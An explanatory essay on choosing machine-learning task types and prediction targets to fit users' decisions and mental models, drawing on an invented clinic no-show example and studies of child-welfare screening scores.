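# Matching the type of machine learning task to the user's mental model

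## Task types, mental models and what users need from an output

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from many past examples and applies it to new cases, such as a scan, a loan application or a clinic booking. The output can be a category, a number, a probability, a place in a ranking, a set of possible answers or a piece of writing. A model's task type is the form of output that a team builds it to give. The team can often choose among several task types, because the same records will support more than one. The choice matters to whoever has to act on the result, because some forms are easy to check but hard to correct, and a form that suits one decision can be useless for another.

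Suppose a clinic has 200 appointments a day. Some patients fail to turn up, and a phone call the day before would remind them, but the reception staff can make only 20 calls. A model forecasts, from past bookings, which of tomorrow's patients will miss their appointments. The receptionist who makes the calls is the model's user. The patients are the people affected, and they never see the forecast. (The clinic and all its figures are an invention.)

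### The task types

A classification model puts each case into one of a fixed list of categories, such as "will miss" and "will attend". A regression model predicts a quantity, such as how many minutes late a patient will arrive or how many of tomorrow's 200 appointments will go unused. Google's *Framing an ML problem*, an introductory guide for developers, describes both as predictive and generation as a separate type, in which the model produces new content such as a summary or a reply to a customer.

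Two other task types, probability estimation and ranking, matter a great deal to people who act on outputs. Probability estimation gives each case a number for how likely an outcome is. Ranking puts the cases in order but doesn't show how likely the outcome is for any of them.

These task types are closely related in practice. Many classifiers compute a score for each case and turn it into a category using a threshold that somebody has to choose. A score orders cases, but it can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome happens. For example, if 100 patients are each given a 30% chance of missing their appointment, about 30 of them miss it.

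A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping the user choose between cases. If one appointment in ten goes unused, a model that gives each of 200 patients a 10% chance of not attending is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the receptionist decide whom to phone. A model could also rank the patients in exactly the right order while giving probabilities twice as high as they should be. The receptionist could still use the ranking as a call list, but anyone planning staff numbers from the percentages would be badly misled.

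### Training task, output and decision

People confuse three things when they talk about what a model does: the task the team trained it on, the output on the screen, and the decision someone then makes. At the clinic, the team might train a classifier on two years of bookings, each marked "attended" or "missed". The software might then show a list sorted by the classifier's scores. The receptionist can use the list to decide whom to phone, or a fixed rule can determine it.

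Google's guide gives an example in which the task type, the mental model and what users need from the output don't match. An app keeps popular videos in fast storage, and its developers train a regression model to predict how many views each video will get. For a video that ends up with 30 views, predictions of 28 and 32 have the same training error, because both are off by two. But the app puts the video in fast storage if the prediction is 32 and leaves it out if the prediction is 28, and the model has no information about that decision.

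Users also can't reliably tell how an output was produced by looking at it. Google notes that developers can use a generative model for classification. At the clinic, a written note about a patient could come from a language model that has processed her record, or from a template that includes a classifier's output of 30%. The receptionist would see much the same paragraph either way, but the two systems would make different errors.

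### One patient, four outputs

Take one patient, booked for 9:40 tomorrow, and show her to the receptionist in four forms.

"Will miss" is the quickest output to act on, because the receptionist can see it and pick up the phone. But if 35 patients have that label, it doesn't help her choose which 20 to call. It also implies far more certainty than the score supports. A patient with a score of 30% gets the label only because the clinic flags everyone at 25% or above. If the scores are calibrated, seven in ten patients with that score will turn up.

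If the receptionist sees a 30% chance of a missed appointment, she knows the patient is more likely to attend than not, so she would not give the 9:40 slot to someone else. She can also compare this patient with one at 12%. But she needs more than this figure to decide whether to call the patient, because she has 20 calls to make and the choice depends on the risks of the other 199 patients.

"12th on the call list" settles that. Twelve is within 20, so she calls. But the position doesn't show the level of risk. The patient in 12th place might have an 8% chance of not showing up on a day of unusually reliable patients, and a 60% chance on a morning of heavy snow. A receptionist therefore can't use the position to decide whether to double-book the slot.

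The note might read: "Missed two of her last five appointments. Booked this one eleven weeks ago. A reminder is advisable." This gives the receptionist two facts she can look up and something to discuss on the phone, such as an earlier date. But she has 199 other notes to read, in no particular order, and the two facts may not have influenced the forecast.

Users interpret, validate and adjust outputs, and the four forms support these uses unequally. Interpreting an output means working out what it refers to and what it implies for the case at hand. Validating it means checking it against evidence from outside the model. Adjusting it means changing the output, or the decision, because of something the model lacked. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes her medication when the electronic record has no information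 about it.

Similarly, the receptionist knows that the 9:40 patient rang this morning to ask about parking. If the output is a 30% chance of a missed appointment, she can lower that estimate. If it is a ranked list, she can move the patient down and phone the patient ranked 21st instead. If it is just the label "will miss", she can only keep or reverse it. All three are harder to validate, because none gives her anything to check before tomorrow morning. The note is easier to validate, but she has to guess how much the call about parking should change the forecast.

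### Mental models

How the receptionist uses any of these depends on what she believes the system is doing. Psychologists call such a working idea a mental model. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, held that people form mental models of everything they deal with, including themselves and other people, and use them to predict and explain what happens. He called these models "neither complete nor accurate" but thought they still guide much of human behaviour.

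Norman distinguished the designer's conception of a system (the design model) from the user's conception of it (the user's model) and from the system image, which is everything the user encounters, including displays, controls, labels, manuals and error messages. Users build their model from the system image because they cannot see the designer's model. Norman's own refrigerator shows how this goes wrong. It had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food", which suggested that each control set the temperature of one compartment. In fact the two controls interacted. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat, and the instructions told users to wait 24 hours to see the result of a change. The misleading labels and slow feedback made it almost impossible for him to work out how to set the temperatures.

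The clinic's receptionist is in a similar and arguably worse position. Her system image may be only two words beside a name. She gets feedback a day late, and when a flagged patient turns up after she has phoned them, she cannot tell whether the call worked or the forecast was wrong.

According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps a user interpret a system, predict what it will do, simulate it mentally and know its limits. Researchers apply the term loosely, however. In a proposal for a 2027 workshop, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers use it interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theories", and that each method of eliciting a mental model rests on its own assumptions about what one is. They also give an example of how a wrong model can cause harm, in which a programmer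 who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A mismatch is a gap between what an output means and what its user thinks it means or needs to learn from it. Three kinds are common.

**The user misreads what the model predicts.** The best-known evidence comes from weather forecasts. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain falls on three in ten days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that meaning, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. The people who misread the forecast understood percentages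 but applied this one to the wrong thing, because the forecast leaves out what the 30% is a share of.

The same paper describes a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that an antidepressant carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. A receptionist could just as easily read a patient's 30% no-show risk as the share of appointments that patient skips. She may also misunderstand which event the model predicts, if the records count a cancellation an hour beforehand as a miss, or if the team trained the model on a proxy target (a recorded outcome used in place of the one the clinic cares about).

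The harm from a misreading depends on the decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella. Those who read the forecast as meteorologists do said 56% on average, and those who thought the figure described the area that would get rain said 51%, a small difference given how much their beliefs differed.

**The user misreads the form of the answer.** She knows that the forecast concerns missed appointments but mistakes a category for a certainty, or a high rank for a high risk. If she uses "will miss" only to decide whom to call, she makes a few unnecessary calls. If she gives the 9:40 slot away, two patients will arrive for it about seven times in ten. Intermediaries can also introduce this mistake. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when forecasters supply percentages, journalists turn them into "it will rain"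 or "it will not rain".

**The user misjudges when the model fails.** Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn a model's error boundary, their term for the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents when it was right and cost 16 cents when it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button to compute the true answer, which neither earned nor lost them money. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so their earnings depended on learning where Marvin failed.

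The workers learned over many rounds. In one condition, Marvin erred on every small circle. One worker first concluded that Marvin erred on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and took until about round 45 to see that colour was irrelevant. Teams scored higher when one simple condition described the errors than when it took two, and scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. The workers saw the right answer after every choice, which made learning easier, and Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants. The clinic's model might be poor for new patients, who have no history to learn from. With late and spoiled feedback, the receptionist probably wouldn't discover this unless somebody told her.

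### Trust and reliance

The receptionist can rely on the model without trusting it. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the extent to which her decisions follow the output. If the clinic's manager orders her to phone the top 20 names every day, she relies on the list completely, whatever she thinks of it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, add trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, since people often trust systems that do not deserve it. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted their human instructors more but relied more on AI, in part because asking an instructor was socially harder. These interviews show that people can rely more on a source they trust less, but not how common this is.

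Users over-rely on a system when they follow its wrong outputs and under-rely on it when they reject its correct ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

How often people follow an AI is also a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Out of 30 recommendations, 20 are right and the person rejects 10. If the person rejects the 10 wrong ones and corrects each, all 30 decisions are right. If the person instead rejects 10 right ones, only 10 decisions are right, an accuracy of 33%.

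The recovery rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers after which the person still decides correctly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that it was below 50% in every group they tested, on visual puzzles and on logic questions. Over-reliance is only part of the reason, because someone who rightly rejects the AI's answer may still not know the correct one. In the puzzle comparison, people working without AI got about a quarter right.

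The word "calibrated" in that title has a second meaning, common in this literature. Visser and colleagues describe calibrated trust as trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. It isn't necessarily linked to calibrated probabilities, since a receptionist who knows that a model is badly calibrated can trust it appropriately little.

All these definitions of reliance assume an answer that can be right or wrong in a single case. A prediction of "will miss" fits this assumption, but a forecast of 30% does not, because it is compatible with the patient either attending or missing the appointment, and its errors show up only across many patients. So if the clinic shows percentages, nobody can identify a particular morning when the receptionist over-relied on them. Showing categories makes over-reliance identifiable, but recovering from a mistaken "will attend" is still hard, because she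 would have to use one of her 20 calls on a patient whom the screen gives her no reason to phone.

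## Choosing what the model predicts

Whether the clinic chooses a label, a percentage or a rank as the output, the team has to decide which event it refers to. A model's target is the exact outcome the team trains it to predict, including the time span. "Missed appointments" is too vague to be a target, because the team still has to decide whether a late cancellation counts as a miss, whether a patient who arrives 25 minutes late has attended, and whether the forecast covers tomorrow's booking or every booking this year.

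When choosing what the model should predict, the team is more likely to build something useful if it starts from the decision the user has to make and looks at the columns in the database afterwards.

### Starting from the user's decision

Before comparing targets, the team should write down what the user decides, which options she has, how far ahead she is looking, and what evidence would convince her that a prediction was right.

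The clinic's receptionist looks one day ahead when she decides which 20 patients to phone. She will consider the forecast of a missed appointment right if the 9:40 slot stands empty tomorrow, but not if the patient cancels at 8:40 and somebody on the waiting list takes the slot.

With these answers the team can compare the targets it might use.

| Candidate target | Fit with the receptionist's decision |
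|---|---|
| The booking system marks tomorrow's appointment "missed" | Right patient and right day, but the mark also covers late cancellations whose slots other patients filled |
| Tomorrow's slot goes unused | Matches the evidence she would accept, though the team has to combine booking and visit records to work it out |
| The patient misses at least one appointment in the next year | Wrong time span |
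| The patient will attend if phoned and miss the appointment if not | Closest to what she needs, but no record contains it, because she either phoned a given patient or didn't |

Predicting over the wrong time span can reverse how patients rank by risk. Suppose one patient has 30 appointments a year and misses each with a probability of 5%, while another has two and misses each with a probability of 30%. If the misses are independent, the first patient has a 79% chance of missing at least one appointment that year (1 − 0.95³⁰) and the second has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²). A model that predicts the yearly target accurately could therefore lead the receptionist to prioritize the first patient, who is less likely to miss any given appointment.

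A target can also suit the decision but be too hard to predict. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) defines a mismatch as a gap between how well a model must perform to be useful and how well it realistically can, which is different from a user misunderstanding an output. The researchers collected 774 cases of AI in use, 261 of them harmful, and used them to develop seven grids on which a team can place an idea before writing any code. The reasoning is easy to apply without the grids. Mediocre speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, because the listener can usually work out what the caller meant, but not for a court transcript, where the exact words matter. The researchers tried the grids on six cases themselves, but have not shown that teams using them make better choices.

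### Proxy targets

The outcome people care about is often missing from the data. No database has a column for "would have come if reminded" or "is in danger at home", so the team has to train the model on a proxy target.

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) describes the problem formally. In slightly different notation, let *T* be the outcome people care about, *U* the outcomes the records contain, and *X* the information available when the model makes its prediction. The team builds a proxy *Y* = *g*(*U*), for instance "marked missed, and nobody else used the slot", and then trains a model *f* so that *f*(*X*) is as close as possible to *Y*.

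The team can measure how well *f* predicts *Y* because it has past values of both, but it can't test *g* because nobody recorded *T*. An accuracy of 95% therefore describes only how well the model predicts the proxy, *Y*. People who know the work have to judge whether *Y* is a good stand-in for *T*.

In an earlier version of the paper, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) describe a case from car finance. A team wanted to match borrowers with car dealers, so it set out to predict whether a dealer would approve a borrower's request. It couldn't get all the dealers' decisions, but an analyst knew that credit scores strongly influenced them, so the team predicted credit scores instead. A model that predicts credit scores can't identify cases where a dealer would turn down someone with a good score.

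Sometimes the most relevant target is the hardest to predict. Doctors would like to know about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 12 hours before it begins. But few signs appear that early, and a model that gives a reliable warning three hours ahead may help more patients. How the target is defined also affects how rare it is. Guo and colleagues cite a comparison of four common ways of framing sepsis prediction, in which the ratio of positive to negative cases ranged from 1:15 to 1:750. Suppose a model catches 90% of the positive cases and wrongly flags 5% of the negative ones. For every true alarm, it raises slightly less than one false alarm at 1:15 and about 42 at 1:750.

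A team may have good reason to predict something other than what its users would prefer. It should discuss the change with them, because otherwise they will keep reading the output as an answer to their original question.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a predictive score at its child maltreatment hotline. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. When someone, perhaps a teacher or a relative, phones to report a concern about a child, a call screener collects what information she can and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the case from 1 to 20. She recommends whether to investigate the family ("screen in") or not ("screen out"), and a supervisor makes the decision. To screen out a case that scores 18 or more, the supervisor must use an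 override procedure.

The score estimates the risk that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. According to Guo and colleagues, the original design also included a second outcome, a new report about a child whose case the county had screened out. Both are proxies for maltreatment, which the county's records can't measure directly.

The screeners were instead judging whether the child was safe now, given what the caller had just alleged. One supervisor gave the example of a report that a 15- or 16-year-old was skipping school. The score could be high because of the family's history with public programmes, but the supervisor did not think truancy put a child of that age at high risk.

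The supervisor and the score could both be right, because a teenager with a long history of contact with the agency may have a high chance of removal within two years and be in no danger this week. Several workers understood this difference, so they didn't find the score especially relevant to their daily decisions. A clearer label would have helped anyone who misread the score, but the model would still have predicted removal within two years instead of assessing the current call.

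The county had reasons to predict long-term risk. Its human services department says the tool is meant, among other things, to reduce failures to detect conditions that may contribute to future maltreatment, reduce intrusive investigations of low-risk families, and make the use of data more consistent (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). A two-year target fits the first aim better than a judgment of immediate safety would. Kawakami and colleagues report that the department's administrators had long disagreed with workers over the workers' focus on short-term risk.

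This complicates the advice to begin with the user's decision. Allegheny's managers and screeners would have given a design team different answers about time span. No single target can satisfy both groups, so they would first have to agree on what screening is for or accept that they need two separate outputs.

Developers of child-welfare algorithms have seldom asked workers what they need. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), which covers the US child welfare system, found that only one study it reviewed had consulted child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs. Kawakami and colleagues cite a similar case in job placement, where data scientists focused on predicting each person's risk of long-term unemployment while caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support.

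Critics also object to the tool's data, which come from 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health services and county jail bookings. They argue that a record in such systems may indicate poverty more than danger. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this concern and mentions reported legal scrutiny of the tool's use of disability information. In its 2024 account, the county still presented the score as part of call screening and stressed that screeners always keep their discretion over how to use it.

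### What the screeners worked out for themselves

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the agency, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched people take calls and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions. A team could do the same before it builds anything.

Most of the workers knew very little about how the tool produced its scores. The county had published documentation, but it gave its own staff little detail because the designers feared that screeners would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. On screen, the workers saw only a number or a message that screening in or out was mandatory.

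So screeners experimented by placing informal bets on what a family's score would be. Some also ran the tool with and without one family member and compared the results. They correctly worked out that repeated reports raise the score and that younger children score higher. They also believed that more people on a report meant a higher score, which is true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lower the score. Some thought a family's welfare records affected the score, but the developers had removed those from the tool in 2018.

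Other results baffled them. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run and could find no change in the data. Experiences like this led some workers to see the tool as unreliable, and one compared using it to "religious faith".

By changing the list of relatives and seeing how the score changed, the screeners could learn which facts affected it, but not what it predicted or how often the prediction came true. They would have needed to know what happened to the families over the next two years to learn that.

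Distrust didn't stop workers from following the score. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode mandatory screen-ins, and workers felt there was an unspoken limit. One supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted to agreeing with a score against their own judgment, which anyone counting overrides would have mistaken for confidence in the tool.

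Workers did reject scores when they had information that the tool lacked. In one case, they thought a score was high because the tool had wrongly included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. An earlier analysis of past decisions, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff could often catch erroneous scores. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers' decisions also narrowed racial disparities in the tool's output. It quotes one worker who thought a prison term from ten years ago had no bearing on the present.

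The interviews cover 13 people at one agency. Their distrust had several causes: a prediction target they considered irrelevant, a score that nobody explained, management pressure, and replies to their feedback that some found dismissive. Kawakami and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the distrust a different target would have removed.

### A trial of a similar score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested whether showing social workers a score with a mismatched target could still help children. The score, used in a large Colorado county, came from the same line of tools as Allegheny's and also ran from 1 to 20. It estimated a child's risk of removal from home within two years. The model relied mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and had no information about the present allegation.

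In this county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. The first time a household came up during the trial, the researchers randomly assigned whether the team could see its score, and that assignment stayed the same if anyone reported the household again. For households with a score available, someone read out the full allegation before looking up the score. The teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases.

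Grimon and Mills judged the result by statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers never had. Children whose teams could see a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. The evidence for this figure is moderate, because chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them.

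The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate within each level of risk, not by investigating the high scorers. They investigated about 30% of reports, and that share hardly varied with the score, whether or not they could see it. When a score was available, the children they did not investigate went on to suffer less harm, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they did investigate, up from 6%.

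When a score was available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and similarly more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could think about how the new allegation compared with it.

### Level of risk and benefit of acting

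Grimon and Mills offer another explanation, which matters for any choice of target. The model predicted how much risk a child faced, while the workers may also have considered how much an investigation would help. Among the children with the highest scores, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might achieve little.

Ranking patients by risk can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much a phone call would help. Suppose one of the clinic's patients has a 60% chance of missing tomorrow's appointment because she has no transport, and a call would lower it only to 55%. Another has a 30% chance because he is forgetful, and a call would lower it to 10%. On average, twenty calls to patients like her would save one appointment, while twenty calls to patients like him would save four. A receptionist who works down a list sorted by risk will call the wrong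 patients first, even if every probability on it is correct.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) distinguishes between tools that identify the riskiest cases and those that identify the most responsive ones, and notes that child welfare agencies normally look for the riskiest. One reason to predict risk is that benefit is much harder to learn. To learn which patients benefit from a call, the clinic would have to phone a random selection of patients for some weeks and compare them with patients it didn't phone. A child protection agency can't make the same comparison, because it would have to ignore serious allegations at random.

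Risk predictions are not neutral either, because earlier decisions affect the recorded outcomes. Suppose the receptionist spent last year phoning everyone with a poor attendance history, and most of them came, so the booking system marked them "attended". A model trained on those records would rate such patients as fairly reliable and put them low on the list. She would then stop phoning them, and they would start missing appointments again. In child protection, an investigation can lead to services that keep a family together or to the child's removal. A model that predicts removal is therefore predicting the agency's own actions as well as the danger to the child.

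The benefit explanation fits the Colorado results, but Grimon and Mills did not measure how much each child would benefit from an investigation. They also couldn't rule out that showing any number at all would have prompted more careful discussion.

The trial also did not compare prediction targets, since every household had either the two-year score or no score. It therefore gives no evidence on whether a forecast of immediate danger would have protected children better or worse. But its results make it hard to argue that a score must answer the user's exact question to be of any use.

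The two counties also prepared their staff differently. In Colorado, managers gave workers examples before the trial of cases that the score should not decide. For example, state law required an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child had no history and a low score. A child with a long history and a high score should not be investigated if the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect. No score triggered a mandatory investigation there. When the trial ended, supervisors could still correctly describe the tool as a summary of family history that did not cover every kind of future risk. Allegheny's workers had received only brief training in running the tool and had a mandatory threshold at 18. Perhaps people can make good use of an imperfect target if they know what it leaves out and are free to act on that knowledge. Nobody has tested this by varying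 the training while keeping the score the same.

### The pull of targets that are easy to predict

A team that has written down its users' needs can still lose track of them once it starts building models. To study how this happens, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 48 students with some training in machine learning played a data scientist at a university during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one task, the university wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it wanted to find students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring.

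For each task, participants had ten yes-or-no answers from a student survey. They could use one answer as the proxy target or join two with "or", which gave 55 candidates (10 single answers and 45 pairs). For the mental health task, the answers included frequent worry about one's mental health, but also frequent hand-washing and online grocery shopping. Software automatically trained a model for any candidate and displayed its sensitivity, the share of students with the proxy outcome whom the model correctly identified.

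Each participant did both tasks, using a different version of the software for each. Three versions recommended targets, and in a baseline version people searched on their own.

| Version | Order of recommendations | Targets people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Easier to predict, less relevant |
| Performance first | Highest sensitivity at the top | Easier to predict, less relevant |
| Relevance first | Closest in meaning to the university's goal at the top | More relevant, harder to predict |
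| Pareto front | Best combinations of relevance and sensitivity at the top | More relevant, harder to predict |

A candidate is on the Pareto front if no other candidate beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. Targets chosen with the Pareto version were more relevant than those chosen with the performance-first version (by 1.34 standard deviations) and the baseline choices (by 1.16). They were also less sensitive than both, by 1.13 and 0.84 standard deviations respectively.

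The baseline result is the most telling because only the sensitivity figure steered people towards sensitivity in that version. On average, they began with relevant targets and moved step by step towards higher-scoring ones. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. They suggest that people pursue a higher figure because figures are easy to compare, whereas relevance takes thought to judge and has no number.

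A rough calculation shows what the drift can cost. For mental health, sensitivity ran from 59% for the hardest of the ten answers to 77% for the easiest. Suppose 100 students need therapy, 80 of them worry often about their mental health, and 30 of them wash their hands often. A model that finds 59% of the worriers reaches about 47 of the students in need. A model that finds 77% of the hand-washers reaches about 23, and it has the better score. (The 80 and the 30 are invented, and the sum leaves out any students whom a model flags by mistake.)

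These results are somewhat circular, because the software estimated relevance with a language model and Guo and colleagues graded people's choices with the same estimates. When they graded them by the participants' own judgments of relevance instead, the pattern held but the gaps shrank, and the difference between the baseline and the Pareto version was no longer clear (p = 0.066).

Guo and colleagues also designed the tasks so that relevance and predictability conflicted. For mental health, they picked survey answers that had this conflict. For academic performance, they relabelled the same data so that the most relevant answer was the hardest to predict. The experiment therefore shows which one people tend to favour when the two conflict, but not how often they conflict in real projects. Guo and colleagues blame fast prototyping, but every version of their software gave fast results, so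 they had no slow version for comparison. Experienced professionals may also be less likely than students to choose predictability over relevance.

The relevance estimates were crude, but they helped. Eighteen of the 24 people who used the Pareto version preferred it to the other version they tried. People using the Pareto version also finished sooner on average, in 286 seconds against 402 for the baseline, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098). A team without such software could get some of the same protection by asking its users to rank the candidate targets before training a model.

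People can't be counted on to notice the drift by themselves. In all four versions, participants rated their final target as "moderately relevant", including those whose target had drifted furthest from the goal.

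## Choosing between a category, a number and a probability

Once the team has chosen an event to predict, it has to decide whether the model should output a category, a number or a probability. The main difference is who sets the threshold for acting.

If the model gives categories, its developers have already set the threshold. If it gives a quantity or a probability, somebody else can set the threshold later and adjust it when circumstances change.

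### The video-caching example

Google's guide uses its video app to make a case for building the threshold in. In the full example, the app has two kinds of fast storage, called caches. It puts a video in the expensive cache if the model predicts 50 or more views, in the cheap cache for 30 to 50, and in neither for fewer than 30.

A regression model learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the true values. If the loss is the squared error and a video ends up with 30 views, predictions of 28 and 32 both have a loss of 2² = 4, so training treats them as equally good. But only the prediction of 32 puts the video in the cheap cache, where it belongs.

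Google's remedy is to "predict the decision". The team labels each past video "no cache", "cheap cache" or "expensive cache" by the number of views it received, and trains a classifier on those labels. For the video with 30 views, "no cache" is now wrong and has a higher loss than "cheap cache", so training pushes the model to get the boundary right.

But the labels discard information. A video with 31 views and one with 49 both become "cheap cache", even though the second almost qualified for the expensive one. If the company buys more storage and lowers the upper boundary from 50 to 45, it can't tell from the classifier's output which videos fall between the two, so it has to relabel its data and retrain the model. With a regression model, a developer would change one number in the app's code.

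Google recommends classification when the thresholds are fixed and regression when they change. Thresholds for caches usually change over time, so Google chooses regression for the same example it used to show regression's weakness.

Regression has another weakness, which the guide doesn't discuss. A model trained on squared error predicts the average outcome, which may be a value that almost never occurs. Suppose half the videos of a certain type get 5 views and the other half get 75. The best prediction by squared error is 40, so the app would put them all in the cheap cache, which is wrong for every video. A model that gave each video a 50% chance of belonging in no cache and a 50% chance of belonging in the expensive one would at least show that the outcomes are split.

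### Harrell's objection

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, takes almost the opposite view to "predict the decision". In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), he argues that a classifier "usurps the decision maker". Sorting patients into "treat" and "don't treat" requires weighing the harm of treating a healthy person against the harm of missing an illness. A developer who builds the categories into the model does this weighing for every future user, even though the consequences of each error differ between users. Harrell wants the model to estimate the probability and the person who faces the consequences to make the decision. He doesn't want a forecast of "it will rain today", for example, because he would rather decide for himself whether the chance of rain justifies the small nuisance of carrying an umbrella.

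Harrell argues that the best decision is often to wait and find out more. He therefore disagrees with doctors' common reply that they need a yes-or-no answer because they have to make a yes-or-no decision in the end. A 40% chance of disease might lead a doctor to order another test. A doctor can also start a patient on a low dose and change it later, and even when an operation is irreversible, the surgeon and patient can choose when to do it. A label hides the uncertainty that would lead a doctor to consider these options.

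A probability also shows how likely the user is to be wrong, which a label such as "healthy" does not. If a doctor decides not to treat a patient with a 10% chance of disease, there is a 10% chance that the decision leaves a sick patient untreated.

Classifiers have particular trouble with rare outcomes. In Harrell's example, 1,000 people in a sample have a disease and 1,000,000 don't. A classifier that labels everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time but misses everyone who is ill. Developers sometimes discard healthy cases until the two groups are about equal. But a classifier trained on data in which half the people are ill won't suit a population where one in 1,000 is. A probability model can use all the data, and the team can adjust its baseline for a new population.

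The clinic has a milder version of this problem. If patients miss one appointment in ten, a model that predicts "will attend" for everybody is 90% accurate. Few patients are more likely to miss an appointment than to keep it, so a classifier that always picks the more likely outcome would flag almost nobody for the receptionist to call.

Harrell accepts classification when the same input nearly always leads to the same outcome. For example, a scanned letter is either an A or a B, and someone using software to read a page has no time to think about uncertain letters. He recommends probabilities when two people with identical records can easily have different outcomes, as with disease or death. The same reasoning applies to missed appointments.

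Google and Harrell agree more than their advice suggests. Google chooses a number for caching, and both would choose a category for letters. They disagree about outcomes that are partly random but have a fixed threshold. Google has the better case if software acts automatically, one organization bears all the consequences of errors and the threshold won't change, because nobody would use the discarded information. Harrell's case is better when a person makes the decision, like the clinic's receptionist, especially if she has information the model lacks or errors affect her differently from other users.

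A team can often train a classifier and keep its scores as well as its labels, but it has to check that the scores are calibrated before presenting them as probabilities.

### Working out the clinic's threshold

If the model gives probabilities, the clinic can calculate the threshold from its own costs. Let *C* be the cost of a phone call and *L* the cost of an unused slot. Let *p* be the probability that a patient will miss the appointment if nobody calls, and *e* the share of those misses that a call would prevent.

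A call costs *C* whatever happens. It saves *L* only if the patient would have missed the appointment, which has probability *p*, and the call changes that, which has probability *e*. The average saving is therefore *p* × *e* × *L*, and the receptionist should call when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose a call costs $4, an unused slot costs $40, and a call prevents half of missed visits. The threshold for calling is a risk of 4 / (0.5 × 40) = 0.2, or 20%. Calling the 9:40 patient, who has a 30% risk, costs $4 and saves $6 on average. Calling a patient with a 12% risk saves $2.40 on average, which is less than the call costs. If the clinic only flags patients at 25% and above, it misses worthwhile calls to those between 20% and 25%.

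The threshold moves when any of the costs change.

| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A call costs $4, an unused slot costs $40, and calls prevent half of misses | 20% |
| An automated call costs $1 and works equally well | 5% |
| The appointment is with a specialist, and an unused slot costs $80 | 10% |
| A waiting list fills half the empty slots, so a miss costs $20 on average | 40% |
| Calls prevent only a quarter of misses | 40% |

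A receptionist who has only labels can't make these changes. Suppose the team set the threshold for the label "will miss" at 20%, and the clinic then starts a waiting list that raises the right threshold to 40%. She should stop calling some of the flagged patients, but a patient at 22% has the same label as one at 70%. For specialist appointments, she should call some of the patients marked "will attend", but she can't distinguish those at 15% from those at 2%. Only the developers can move the threshold, and one threshold can't suit both kinds of appointment.

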